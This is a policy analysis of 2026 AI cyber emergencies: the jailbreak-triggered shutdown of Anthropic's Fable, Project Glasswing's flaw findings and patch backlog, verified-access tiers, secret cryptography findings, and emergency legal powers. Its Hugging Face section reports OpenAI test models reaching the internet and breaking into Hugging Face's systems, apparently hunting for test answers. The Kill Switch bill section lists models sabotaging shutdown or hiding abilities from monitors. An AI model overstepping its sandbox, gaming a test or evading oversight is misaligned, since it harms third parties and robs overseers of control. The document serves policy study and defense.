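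A shared scale for judging jailbreaks would have made it easier to agree on an end point. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure.

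### What remains undisclosed

Both sides agree that Amazon's technique got past one of Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic did not take the model down until it received the order. The table lists other facts that would help settle whether the order was justified.

| Undisclosed fact | The order looks prudent if | It looks excessive if |
|---|---|---|
| Who had used the jailbreak | A hostile group was already using it | Only researchers had used it |
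| What it could unlock | Government tests got abilities that other models lack | Government tests matched Anthropic's |
| When the government ran its tests | Before June 12 | Only after the order |
| What officials told Anthropic beforehand | They explained the problem and it refused to act | They gave it 90 minutes and no details |
| Why the order included Mythos | There was separate evidence that a hostile government could get it | It was included only because it shares Fable's underlying model |

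On the public evidence, the order looks excessive, mainly because other models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do. But Anthropic itself ran the tests that showed this, and they covered only the examples in one report. A skilled attacker might have done more with the same technique. CAISI's findings would help settle the question, since its researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, while the official who spoke to Axios said CAISI had found the company's first changes inadequate.

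### Narrower options

Officials could have left Mythos available to its vetted American users and required Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests on Fable to a weaker model. This partial restriction would have taken effect at once, but it depended on a classifier to recognize cybersecurity requests, and a jailbreak might fool that classifier too. Officials could instead have given Anthropic the evidence and three days to fix the problem, and threatened an export order if it failed, but people could have kept using the jailbreak during those three days. Or they could have left Fable running while Anthropic searched its records for the jailbreak and reported any use to the government, but monitoring catches an attack only after it has begun.

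Suppose, using invented figures, that a full shutdown costs users and defenders $100 million a day and prevents all the harm from a jailbreak, which would be $5 billion a day if the jailbreak is dangerous. A partial restriction costs $10 million a day and prevents 80 percent of the harm. The full shutdown is then worth its extra cost only if there is more than a 9 percent chance that the jailbreak is dangerous. But if attackers could do 95 percent of the same harm with other models, the full shutdown would prevent at most $250 million of harm a day, and the partial restriction at most $200 million. The extra $50 million of harm prevented would be less than the extra $90 million cost, even if the jailbreak were certainly dangerous.

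An official who had just heard Amazon's warning might therefore have had good reason to shut down Fable overnight. The most important next step was to check what other models could do, which was quick to do. Anthropic had already compared Fable with other models by the evening of June 12, and CAISI could probably have repeated the comparison over the weekend. The restrictions lasted until June 30.

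## Getting capable AI to defenders in time

A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so keeping it from everyone slows both groups, though not equally. A hospital has to close every flaw an intruder could reach, while the intruder needs only one. But software companies can search their own source code, which outsiders often cannot see, and a single patch protects every customer who installs it. A head start therefore helps defenders a lot if they can turn the model's findings into installed patches before attackers get a similar model.

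### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing, its program for defenders, on April 7, 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public. The program is a staged release, in which a developer gives a product to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) reports that the first group had more than 40 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

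Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic produced that figure itself from a survey of some of its partners.

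It is hard to say how much of this was due to the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit (a working attack on a known flaw). On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months.

The gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the practical benefit was probably fewer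 false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

These findings are stronger evidence for withholding the model from the public than for the claim that defenders needed it, because the clearest improvement was in building attacks. This skill also helps defenders, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves an engineer from checking by hand.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

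Much of the software companies rely on is open source, and volunteers maintain a lot of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Patches took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies that used another Claude model to repair their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

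The early figures were bound to look poor, because software companies and researchers usually allow 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. But the gap between findings and fixes kept growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's public record of its open-source scan. Between September 8 and November 2, the number of findings rose by 11,813, to 37,966, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15, to 217.

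VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and the analyst, Patrick Garrity, had suspected from the start that Glasswing was partly marketing. Comparing 217 repairs with 37,966 findings also makes the repair rate look worse than it is. Many of the findings are possible flaws that no person has confirmed, and Anthropic says it probably misses patches that maintainers release without an announcement. The 217 repairs are about 4 percent of the roughly 5,500 open-source flaws that Anthropic says it has verified, which is still very low after seven months.

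Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 publicly cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if the program got flaws fixed before attackers found them. The rise in findings marked as duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in the same eight weeks, is more worrying. Garrity attributes it to other people finding the same flaws while the reports waited, which would mean that attackers could find them too.

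Suppose a group of maintainers can fix 50 flaws a week, and a new model raises reports to 200 a week. The backlog grows by 150 a week and reaches 3,900 after half a year. If the maintainers fix flaws in the order they were reported, they will take 78 weeks to reach one reported that day.

| Situation | Backlog after 26 weeks | Wait for a newly reported flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 200 reports and 50 fixes a week, oldest first | 3,900 | 78 weeks |
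| A better model doubles the reports | 9,100 | 182 weeks |
| More staff double the fixes | 2,600 | 26 weeks |
| 50 fixes a week, with the most serious tenth first | 3,900 | Under a week if serious, 130 weeks if not |

If maintainers can fix only 20 flaws a week, doubling the number of reports doesn't get more flaws fixed. Sorting the reports by severity doesn't shorten the backlog either, but it lets maintainers fix the 20 most dangerous flaws reported each week. Judging severity better may therefore matter more than finding more flaws. The sorting has to be accurate, though, and attackers can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

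The same problem arose with vaccines, which did little good after approval until factories could make enough of them. In October, when it started a program to support operators of power grids, water systems and open-source projects, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a plan to shift support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed. A free scanning service that the company launched in October works against this shift, because it leaves more of the checking to maintainers. According to Garrity, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they got from the service, judged six to be minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

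AI can also write patches, but The Hacker News cites research by two security companies showing that these patches can introduce new flaws. Someone still has to review them, and then hospitals and water companies have to install them, sometimes on machines they can't easily switch off.

The US government has tried to improve coordination. On July 14 it announced Gold Eagle, which FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026) describes as a government-industry effort to find and fix flaws that AI has made easier to spot. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the program is a clearinghouse that the Treasury helps run, set up under the June executive order on AI and cybersecurity. A clearinghouse can remove duplicates and send the worst flaws to the right people first, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to fix them.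 A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be a valuable target for attackers.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test with some of their safeguards turned off, and were apparently looking for the test's answers. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
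| June 27 | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to unexpected activity in an earlier run of the test, which they allow to continue |
| July 8 | Models under test reach the public internet |
| July 11–13 | The models break into Hugging Face's systems |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
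| July 20 | OpenAI connects its models to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI found the connection a week after the intrusion ended, and partly by luck. The alert on July 19 was about something else that models under test had done inside OpenAI's network. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the models' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that its intruder had taken the same ones. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped, as with other incidents that companies discover late. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

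Hugging Face had meanwhile investigated the attack without knowing its source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder left a log of more than 17,000 actions. The team wanted AI to reconstruct the attack and identify which credentials the intruder had taken and which actions were decoys. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The requests had to include real attack commands from the log, and the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

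The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data from leaving the company. The team estimated that AI let it do in hours what usually takes days.

Nobody outside Hugging Face knows how much harm the refusals did. The company did not name the providers, and it did not disclose how long it spent on blocked requests or whether they delayed containing the intruder. Since the whole analysis took hours, the harm was probably small. The same refusals could delay a hospital by several days if it had no spare computing power and no engineers who could set up another model. During that time, it might not know which passwords the intruder had.

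The blogger Willison (2026) considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming security. It does show that a safeguard can stop a legitimate defender in the middle of an attack. But the attackers were a developer's own models, running without their usual safeguards for a test, so the breach is little evidence of how often criminals have better tools than their victims. Hugging Face itself wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." It advised defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.

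That is good advice, although Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and benefits when people use them. Other advocates of wider access also have commercial interests. In August, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell the models that defenders would buy. The warning may still be right, but a hospital deciding what to pay for should look for evidence from sources that don't sell the product.

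### Verified access for defenders

A log of attack commands contains the same text whoever submits it, so a safeguard based only on the text will block some defenders or let some attackers through. Providers can make fewer of these errors with verified access, in which an organization proves its identity and purpose beforehand and the provider then relaxes the safeguards on its account.

OpenAI has such a program and added Hugging Face to it after the breach (OpenAI, 2026). In September, the company initially limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access. The lowest is for defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis. The second adds authorized attacks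 on a customer's own systems to find weaknesses. The third has the fewest safeguards and is for a few organizations with permission to test safety systems.

The Hacker News gives results for one Claude model on 50 simulated attacks.

| Access | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 50 | 0 |
| Defensive work | 46 | Not given |
| Authorized attacks | 0 | 34 |
| No safeguards | 0 | 34 |

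The defensive level therefore gives users little ability to attack. But these tasks were attacks, so the results don't measure how often the safeguards still block someone investigating a break-in. A better test of this would submit logs from past incidents and count the refusals.

At the second level, the safeguards stopped nothing, so a dishonest employee or anyone who stole a verified user's login could attack with the model's full ability. Such a theft is plausible, since Hugging Face lost several credentials in July. An attacker who breaks into a verified security company might also take its access to the model.

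Detecting stolen logins quickly can make up for much of the risk of admitting more defenders. Suppose a program admits 50 organizations with 20 verified users each, and thieves steal an average of 1 in 1,000 logins a year. They would steal one login a year, and if the provider takes 30 days to notice, criminals would have 30 days of use. With 2,000 organizations, they would steal 40 logins a year and have 1,200 days of use. If the provider notices in one day, that total falls to 40 days, close to that of the small program.

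Detecting misuse is hard because legitimate security work looks like an attack. A provider can check whether the target belongs to the customer, require a second person to approve the riskiest tasks, and keep a separate record for each user. These measures also help against insiders, who would pass any identity check. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes security specialists as accepting closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters. Some victims of an attack will not want to send their stolen passwords to another company, so even with verified access available, they will still need a model they can run themselves.

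Defenders also have to apply before they need access. A week-long application is a minor nuisance in a quiet month, but during a break-in it could take longer than the attack itself. Providers could reduce delays by approving hospitals, utilities and maintainers of important software in advance, and by keeping staff on call to approve others in an emergency. The paperwork is harder for volunteers than for large companies, even though some volunteers maintain code that runs on millions of machines.

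### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography keeps bank transfers private and proves that a website is genuine. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A weakness in that mathematics is much harder to repair than an ordinary software flaw, because engineers may have to replace the method in every system that uses it, which can take years.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the affected methods or publish how they found the weaknesses, which they said were not an immediate threat to the public.

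A replacement already exists in post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The two companies said the weaknesses do not affect the versions adopted as US standards. They moved the deadline for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier the NSA had urged a faster switch, and eight large technology companies supported the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

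The government had known for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks since the summer between officials and at least three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. The companies thought they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power, but they had not done so.

Publishing the methods would have helped attackers, but saying almost nothing also did harm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes a week of increasingly dire rumors that common encryption methods had failed and that banks might be vulnerable within days. People also confused the secret findings with papers Anthropic had already published on a different kind of cryptography.

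Secrecy also makes the findings harder to check. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two earlier results because they affected no system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can test a complete attack by running its code, while checking a partial weakness often takes human experts. When a company withholds a partial result, the public has to rely on the few people allowed to see it.

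To compare secrecy with warning, suppose that replacing the weak methods takes 36 months after a public warning, and that a hostile government would find the same weakness by itself in month 24. A warning without details makes that government search harder, so it finds the weakness in month 22.

| Policy | Attackers can use the weakness from | Replacement finished by | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
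| Publish everything at once | Month 0 | Month 36 | 36 |
| Warn at once, without details | Month 22 | Month 36 | 14 |
| Warn after six months, without details | Month 22 | Month 42 | 20 |
| Warn at once and name the affected methods | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 |

An early warning without details is much better than full publication, and each month of silence adds a month of exposure. The last row assumes that naming the methods helps attackers find the weakness four months sooner but lets engineers replace the right systems first and finish six months sooner. If those two figures were reversed, naming the methods would be a mistake. Only the companies and the government have the information to estimate the figures. The table also leaves out data that attackers copy now and decrypt later. Some of that data, such as medical records and state secrets, may need protection for decades, so the delay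 does more harm than the table shows.

Some of the months since the summer may have gone into confirming the findings and preparing guidance, which would have been time well spent. But officials could have urged a faster switch without revealing that AI had found anything, because the threat from quantum computers was already a good reason for it.

VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because it feared China could steal the results, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays the New York Times' report that the NSA wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the agency has disputed these accounts, so the terms of any request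 remain uncertain.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have an interest in continuing the work, but a pause would bind only the companies that agreed to it. However, an adversary who stole a result could learn of the weakness years early, and VandeHei notes that the companies are responsible for their own security.

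The value of further research depends on which cryptographic methods it examines. Defenders already know they should replace the old methods, so finding a more powerful attack on those would do little more than make the switch more urgent, and the attack would be dangerous if someone stole it. Research on the replacements could change what everyone switches to. Johnson reports that Anthropic's published papers describe theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum methods, though not serious enough to abandon them. If a worse weakness exists, engineers need to know before they spend years installing the new methods. A pause on both kinds of research would therefore be too broad. Restricting research on attacks against the old methods to a small, well-guarded team, while work on the new ones continued, would avoid most of the danger and keep most of the benefit.

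## Settling powers, deadlines and limits before an emergency

Officials who write emergency rules after an alarm must write them quickly, usually with one company or product in mind. In June 2026, officials used an existing export rule to restrict two AI models without having agreed on what would end the restriction. A government can settle most such questions before an emergency, much as Ugandan researchers kept a vaccine trial ready for the next Ebola outbreak.

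### Who may act, and under what law

Governments can use general emergency powers, pass a law written for AI, or rely on agreements with companies.

General powers are available at once and may cover a threat nobody foresaw. The Center for a New American Security counts more than 130 legal powers that a US president can activate by declaring a national emergency. Many are poorly suited to AI. Presidents have most often used the power to control international transactions, but it requires a threat largely from abroad, so it might not cover an American model that escapes its American operator. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can make federal civilian agencies disconnect unsafe software within days, but it cannot give a private hospital the same order. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry, but its main powers lapsed in the fall of 2025. By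 February 2026 Congress had extended the law through September, according to Lawfare.

A law written for AI can set a clear standard, which a court is more likely to uphold. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argues that Congress should write such a law if Washington wants to switch models on and off. But legislators have to guess which events will matter. Agreements with companies are easier to change than laws, but they fail when a company refuses, and a company may agree only because it fears something worse.

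Preparation has failed if officials spend the first days of an emergency looking for a legal basis to act, or if two departments each think the other is in charge. Wasil and colleagues want governments to prevent the second problem by dividing responsibilities beforehand.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its power under EU law to have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets it ask for safety measures after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can make a company's promises legally binding. Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover. But the EU's AI Office describes informal talks with companies as its "first tool of choice", so the system seems better suited to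 a problem that develops over weeks than to one that needs a response overnight.

The United States had no federal law of this kind by December 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was still in committee. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would have barred states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports. According to a summary published on November 19, a revised version would let states keep stricter laws, but the sponsors had not yet released its text.

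States have acted mainly on disclosure and reporting. Illinois has joined California and New York with a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state's emergency management agency will administer the law, so the reports should reach people who are used to responding to disasters.

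### Which actions each trigger allows

A law can attach a fixed action to each trigger, or let officials choose any proportionate response. Fixed actions are faster, and staff can practice them, but they may be useless in a case nobody imagined. Discretion covers such cases, but people may argue over what is proportionate. Both approaches have failed. Staff following fixed rules have carried out actions they knew would not help, and officials with discretion have started with the most drastic option because they had never prepared a smaller one.

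The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) combines a narrow trigger with wide discretion. The draft covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that would take more than $100 million of computing to train. These companies would need to be able to suspend accounts, cut off users, stop a model from running or shut it down. The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include a model sabotaging an attempt to shut it down, hiding an ability from a monitoring system, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through behavior its developer did not intend.

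An emergency order would therefore have to wait until something had happened. The jailbreak behind the June order probably would not have qualified, because researchers found it by testing and no one has publicly linked it to damage on that scale. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, might not qualify either. The breach began inside a test, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach also involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers companies that offer their systems to others. A lawyer could argue that the testing exclusion ended when the models escaped, since the bill defines one kind of testing as taking place in a controlled environment. Congress could settle this by stating that an escape from a test counts.

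Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a new agency with more options.

| What reviewers find | What the agency could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people who misuse the model | Narrower access, conditions on use and better records |
| A highly dangerous ability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
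| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

Officials can start with a small measure and widen it as evidence comes in, or start with a large one and narrow it. Starting small suits a hosted model when a partial restriction would prevent most of the harm. Starting large is safer when a single day's delay could allow irreversible damage, as when a developer is about to publish a dangerous model's weights. Either approach has failed if the evidence has changed a great deal by the tenth day but the restriction has not.

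### When nobody decides in time

A rule that sets a deadline for officials must specify what happens if they miss it. Under the 1938 US drug law, a drug was approved if the FDA did not respond within sixty days. Under the Kill Switch bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Rasser prefers the opposite default, in which an emergency order lapses unless officials issue a written finding within 30 days.

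Officials have little reason to hurry if a restriction stays in place when they miss the deadline for a decision. But if the restriction ends instead, a developer might hand over records slowly and wait for the deadline to pass. The law could prevent this by pausing the deadline until the records arrive.

The default can also change over time. A restriction on a hosted model that causes little disruption could start automatically if nobody decides within a few hours, then end if nobody renews it. Publishing a dangerous model's weights should remain prohibited unless the agency approves it, because nobody can undo publication. Defaults should rarely be needed, so if they settle most cases, the agency is short of staff or is avoiding decisions.

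### Expiry, review and compensation

A restriction can last until officials lift it, end on a fixed date, or end when the developer meets a condition such as passing a test. An open-ended restriction keeps protecting people if an investigation runs late. A fixed date, or sunset clause, makes officials justify extending the restriction. A condition gives the developer a reason to fix the problem, but it has to be achievable. A rule has failed if nobody can say what would end the restriction. The draft Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders.

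The agency that issued an order can review it fastest but has a reason to defend it. A court is more independent, but it may take weeks and need technical help. The Kill Switch bill provides for both kinds of review and allows 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. CNAS wants a separate board to investigate incidents afterward, with full-time members and the power to demand documents. It would replace the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose part-time members completed only three major investigations before the government dismissed them in early 2025. The old board's report on a 2023 breach at Microsoft took almost a year and found that the company could have prevented the breach.

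A thorough review after an emergency comes too late to decide whether a restriction should continue, so a government also needs a quick one during the emergency. A review fails if the same officials impose the restriction, judge it and keep their reasons secret.

Someone also has to bear the losses from a restriction. If users bear them, the government has little reason to keep the restriction short. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. If the developer pays, it has a reason to build better safeguards but also to hide problems. If taxpayers pay, developers may report problems more readily, but officials worried about their budget may act too late.

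Congress set a precedent for public payment in 1976. Insurers refused to cover the swine flu vaccine, so before vaccination began, Congress made the federal government liable for vaccine injuries. For AI, a government could pay affected customers a modest fixed rate for each day of an emergency restriction, whether or not the alarm proved real. If it paid only after false alarms, officials would have a reason never to admit one. The draft Kill Switch Act doesn't provide for compensation, so courts would probably decide who pays.

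### Plans, draft agreements and exercises

CNAS recommends written plans that list the legal powers available for each kind of AI emergency and the officials who must be notified. This would save time, because ordinary federal rulemaking can take two to three years. But a plan cannot give the government legal powers it lacks, and it goes out of date. The government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantively revise it for eight years.

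Officials can fill some gaps in emergency powers by drafting laws before they need them. In 2020 Congress took slightly over a week to negotiate and pass the CARES Act, the main economic relief law of the pandemic. A ready draft could let Congress grant a specific power just as quickly, without giving officials broad powers beforehand. A draft law would not help in the first hours of an attack.

Chatham House, a London research institute, similarly recommends settling the core of an international AI agreement in advance and leaving separate parts that governments can choose to fit the crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cut the use of a group of refrigerant gases. The United States led the drafting years before enough governments were willing to sign, so the final agreement came faster. The example supports preparing for the months after a crisis more than for its first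 three days, since governments must still agree to even a finished draft. For those first days, Chatham House proposes national powers that take effect automatically when agreed triggers are met, with limits set by courts.

Zhang and colleagues propose advance safety commitments for Chinese developers, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Such commitments could make an emergency less likely, but officials would still need rules on who may restrict a model during one. The EU's code of practice helps by asking companies to estimate when they will pass their highest current risk level, so that authorities have time to plan.

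Exercises can show whether such plans work. CISA's partnership with industry ran two AI exercises in 2024. The first brought together the FBI, the NSA, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and officials from four allied countries. CNAS reports that both informed a January 2025 playbook on sharing information voluntarily, but does not describe what went wrong. Chatham House found that its exercises made participants consider the wider consequences of their choices. These results are modest, and neither account includes a performance measure, such as the time taken to reach the right person or confirm a report.

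In a more useful exercise, a developer would carry out an order on a test system while someone timed it. In June, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, a problem that a drill could have revealed in an afternoon.

### Spare capacity as insurance

Deciding quickly in an emergency requires people who can test a model that week. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a budget of about $10 million a year and the UK AI Security Institute has about $88 million, according to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026). The British institute also has priority access to a national computing program worth more than $2 billion. Rasser estimates that CAISI has about 30 staff. CNAS's 2025 plan would give CAISI 100 people and $59.2 million a year, including $5 million for computing.

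The extra $49 million a year is like an insurance premium. Suppose a needless shutdown costs users $100 million a day, and a better-staffed CAISI could end it after 3 days instead of 18. That would save $1.5 billion, so the premium would be worth paying if such shutdowns happened more than about once in 30 years. If a shutdown cost only $10 million a day, the premium would be worth paying only if shutdowns happened more than about once every three years. Raising CAISI's budget to the British level would cost another $29 million a year, which would pay off only if the extra staff shortened the shutdown further or caught dangers a smaller staff would miss.

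Testers do useful work between emergencies, unlike a vaccine factory that sits idle. Rasser argues that a 72-hour review is feasible because staff would compare one specific claim with results they already had. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five companies to test models before release. But funding alone will not give testers access to models that companies use only internally, and CNAS found no government oversight of what those models can do.

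### The case against broad emergency powers

Critics of emergency powers can cite recent examples. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on secret safety measures and on lawmakers who called the government's strategy "ad-hoc." The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects to a process conducted entirely in private. A law could require officials to give the affected company the full evidence at once and publish an unclassified finding by a set date. This is weak protection if the same officials decide what to classify, because they can publish a finding that explains nothing.

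Officials can also use a power to punish or threaten a company. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that in February 2026, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms within days. Favoritism would be harder if an agency's leaders served fixed terms and the agency had to run the same test on rival models. But courts often defer to the government on national security, and a threat can work even if officials never issue an order that a judge could review.

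Emergency measures also tend to outlast the reasons for them. A sunset clause helps only if renewal takes real effort. US law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, yet presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. A stronger safeguard would be to require new evidence for each renewal and approval from a different body, though that body may also come to approve renewals out of habit.

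Finally, developers may stop reporting problems if a report can lead to a shutdown. When the Cyber Safety Review Board investigated Chinese intrusions into telecommunications networks, companies became reluctant to share information, and the board could not compel them to. Lawmakers can protect companies that report promptly and punish those that conceal incidents, but investigators can't demand records of an incident they don't know about. CNAS cites a warning from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, that an incident can stay hidden if it does not spread beyond a company's own systems. Protections for employees who come forward can bring some of these incidents to light, if employees recognize the danger and are willing to risk their careers.

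### A 72-hour case

Suppose a hospital group reports on Monday at 9 a.m. that intruders have used a jailbreak on a hosted model to break into its systems. Officials do not know whether the model gave the intruders any new ability. Based on similar past reports, they estimate a 5 percent chance that the danger is real. If it is real, attackers using the model will do $1 billion of harm a day.

The developer can block all cybersecurity requests, which costs users $10 million a day and prevents 80 percent of the harm. It can instead shut the model down, which costs $100 million a day and prevents all of it. These figures and those that follow are invented.

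The government has agreed on the rules beforehand:

- If no official decides by 3 p.m. on Monday, the developer blocks cybersecurity requests.
- A government laboratory tests the jailbreak by Tuesday at 9 a.m.
- A separate team searches the developer's records for attacks, and an independent reviewer decides what to do by Thursday at 9 a.m.
- Any restriction ends after 14 days unless the reviewer renews it in writing.

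The laboratory test and the search each detect 90 percent of real dangers and wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless cases. The table gives each option's expected daily cost, including harm from attacks, with the lowest in bold.

| Evidence so far | Chance of real danger | Leave the model alone | Block cybersecurity requests | Shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: one report | 5% | $50 million | **$20 million** | $100 million |
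| Tuesday: test finds no danger | 0.6% | **$6 million** | $11 million | $100 million |
| Tuesday: test finds danger | 32% | $321 million | **$74 million** | $100 million |
| Thursday: search also finds attacks | 81% | $810 million | $172 million | **$100 million** |
| Thursday: search finds no attacks | 5% | $50 million | **$20 million** | $100 million |

The default is therefore the right first step. There is an 86 percent chance that the test finds no danger and the developer lifts the block on Tuesday. This plan costs about $58 million on average over the three days, including the six hours before the block starts, compared with $150 million for leaving the model alone and $300 million for shutting it down.

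If the test finds danger but the search finds no attacks, the two results cancel out and the chance is 5 percent again. Blocking is still the cheapest option and will look that way until someone learns more, so without a sunset clause, a restriction based on one unconfirmed report could last for years. The 14-day limit gives the developer time to fix the jailbreak and the laboratory time to test the fix. If neither has finished by then, letting the restriction lapse would cost an average of $30 million a day more than keeping it, so the reviewer should renew it and explain why.

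Suppose that hospitals and software companies are using the same model to repair their systems, so that either restriction costs another $50 million a day. On Monday, blocking cybersecurity requests has an expected cost of $70 million a day, while leaving the model alone still costs $50 million. The model should now keep running while the laboratory tests it, and the default should change to match. If the laboratory finds danger, blocking becomes the better choice, at $124 million a day compared with $321 million.

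With a 5 percent chance of danger, blocking is worthwhile only if it costs users less than $40 million a day. If the developer had already verified the hospitals and software companies, it could exempt them and bring the cost back toward $10 million. Blocking everyone else on Monday would then be worthwhile again, as long as few attackers had stolen a verified login.
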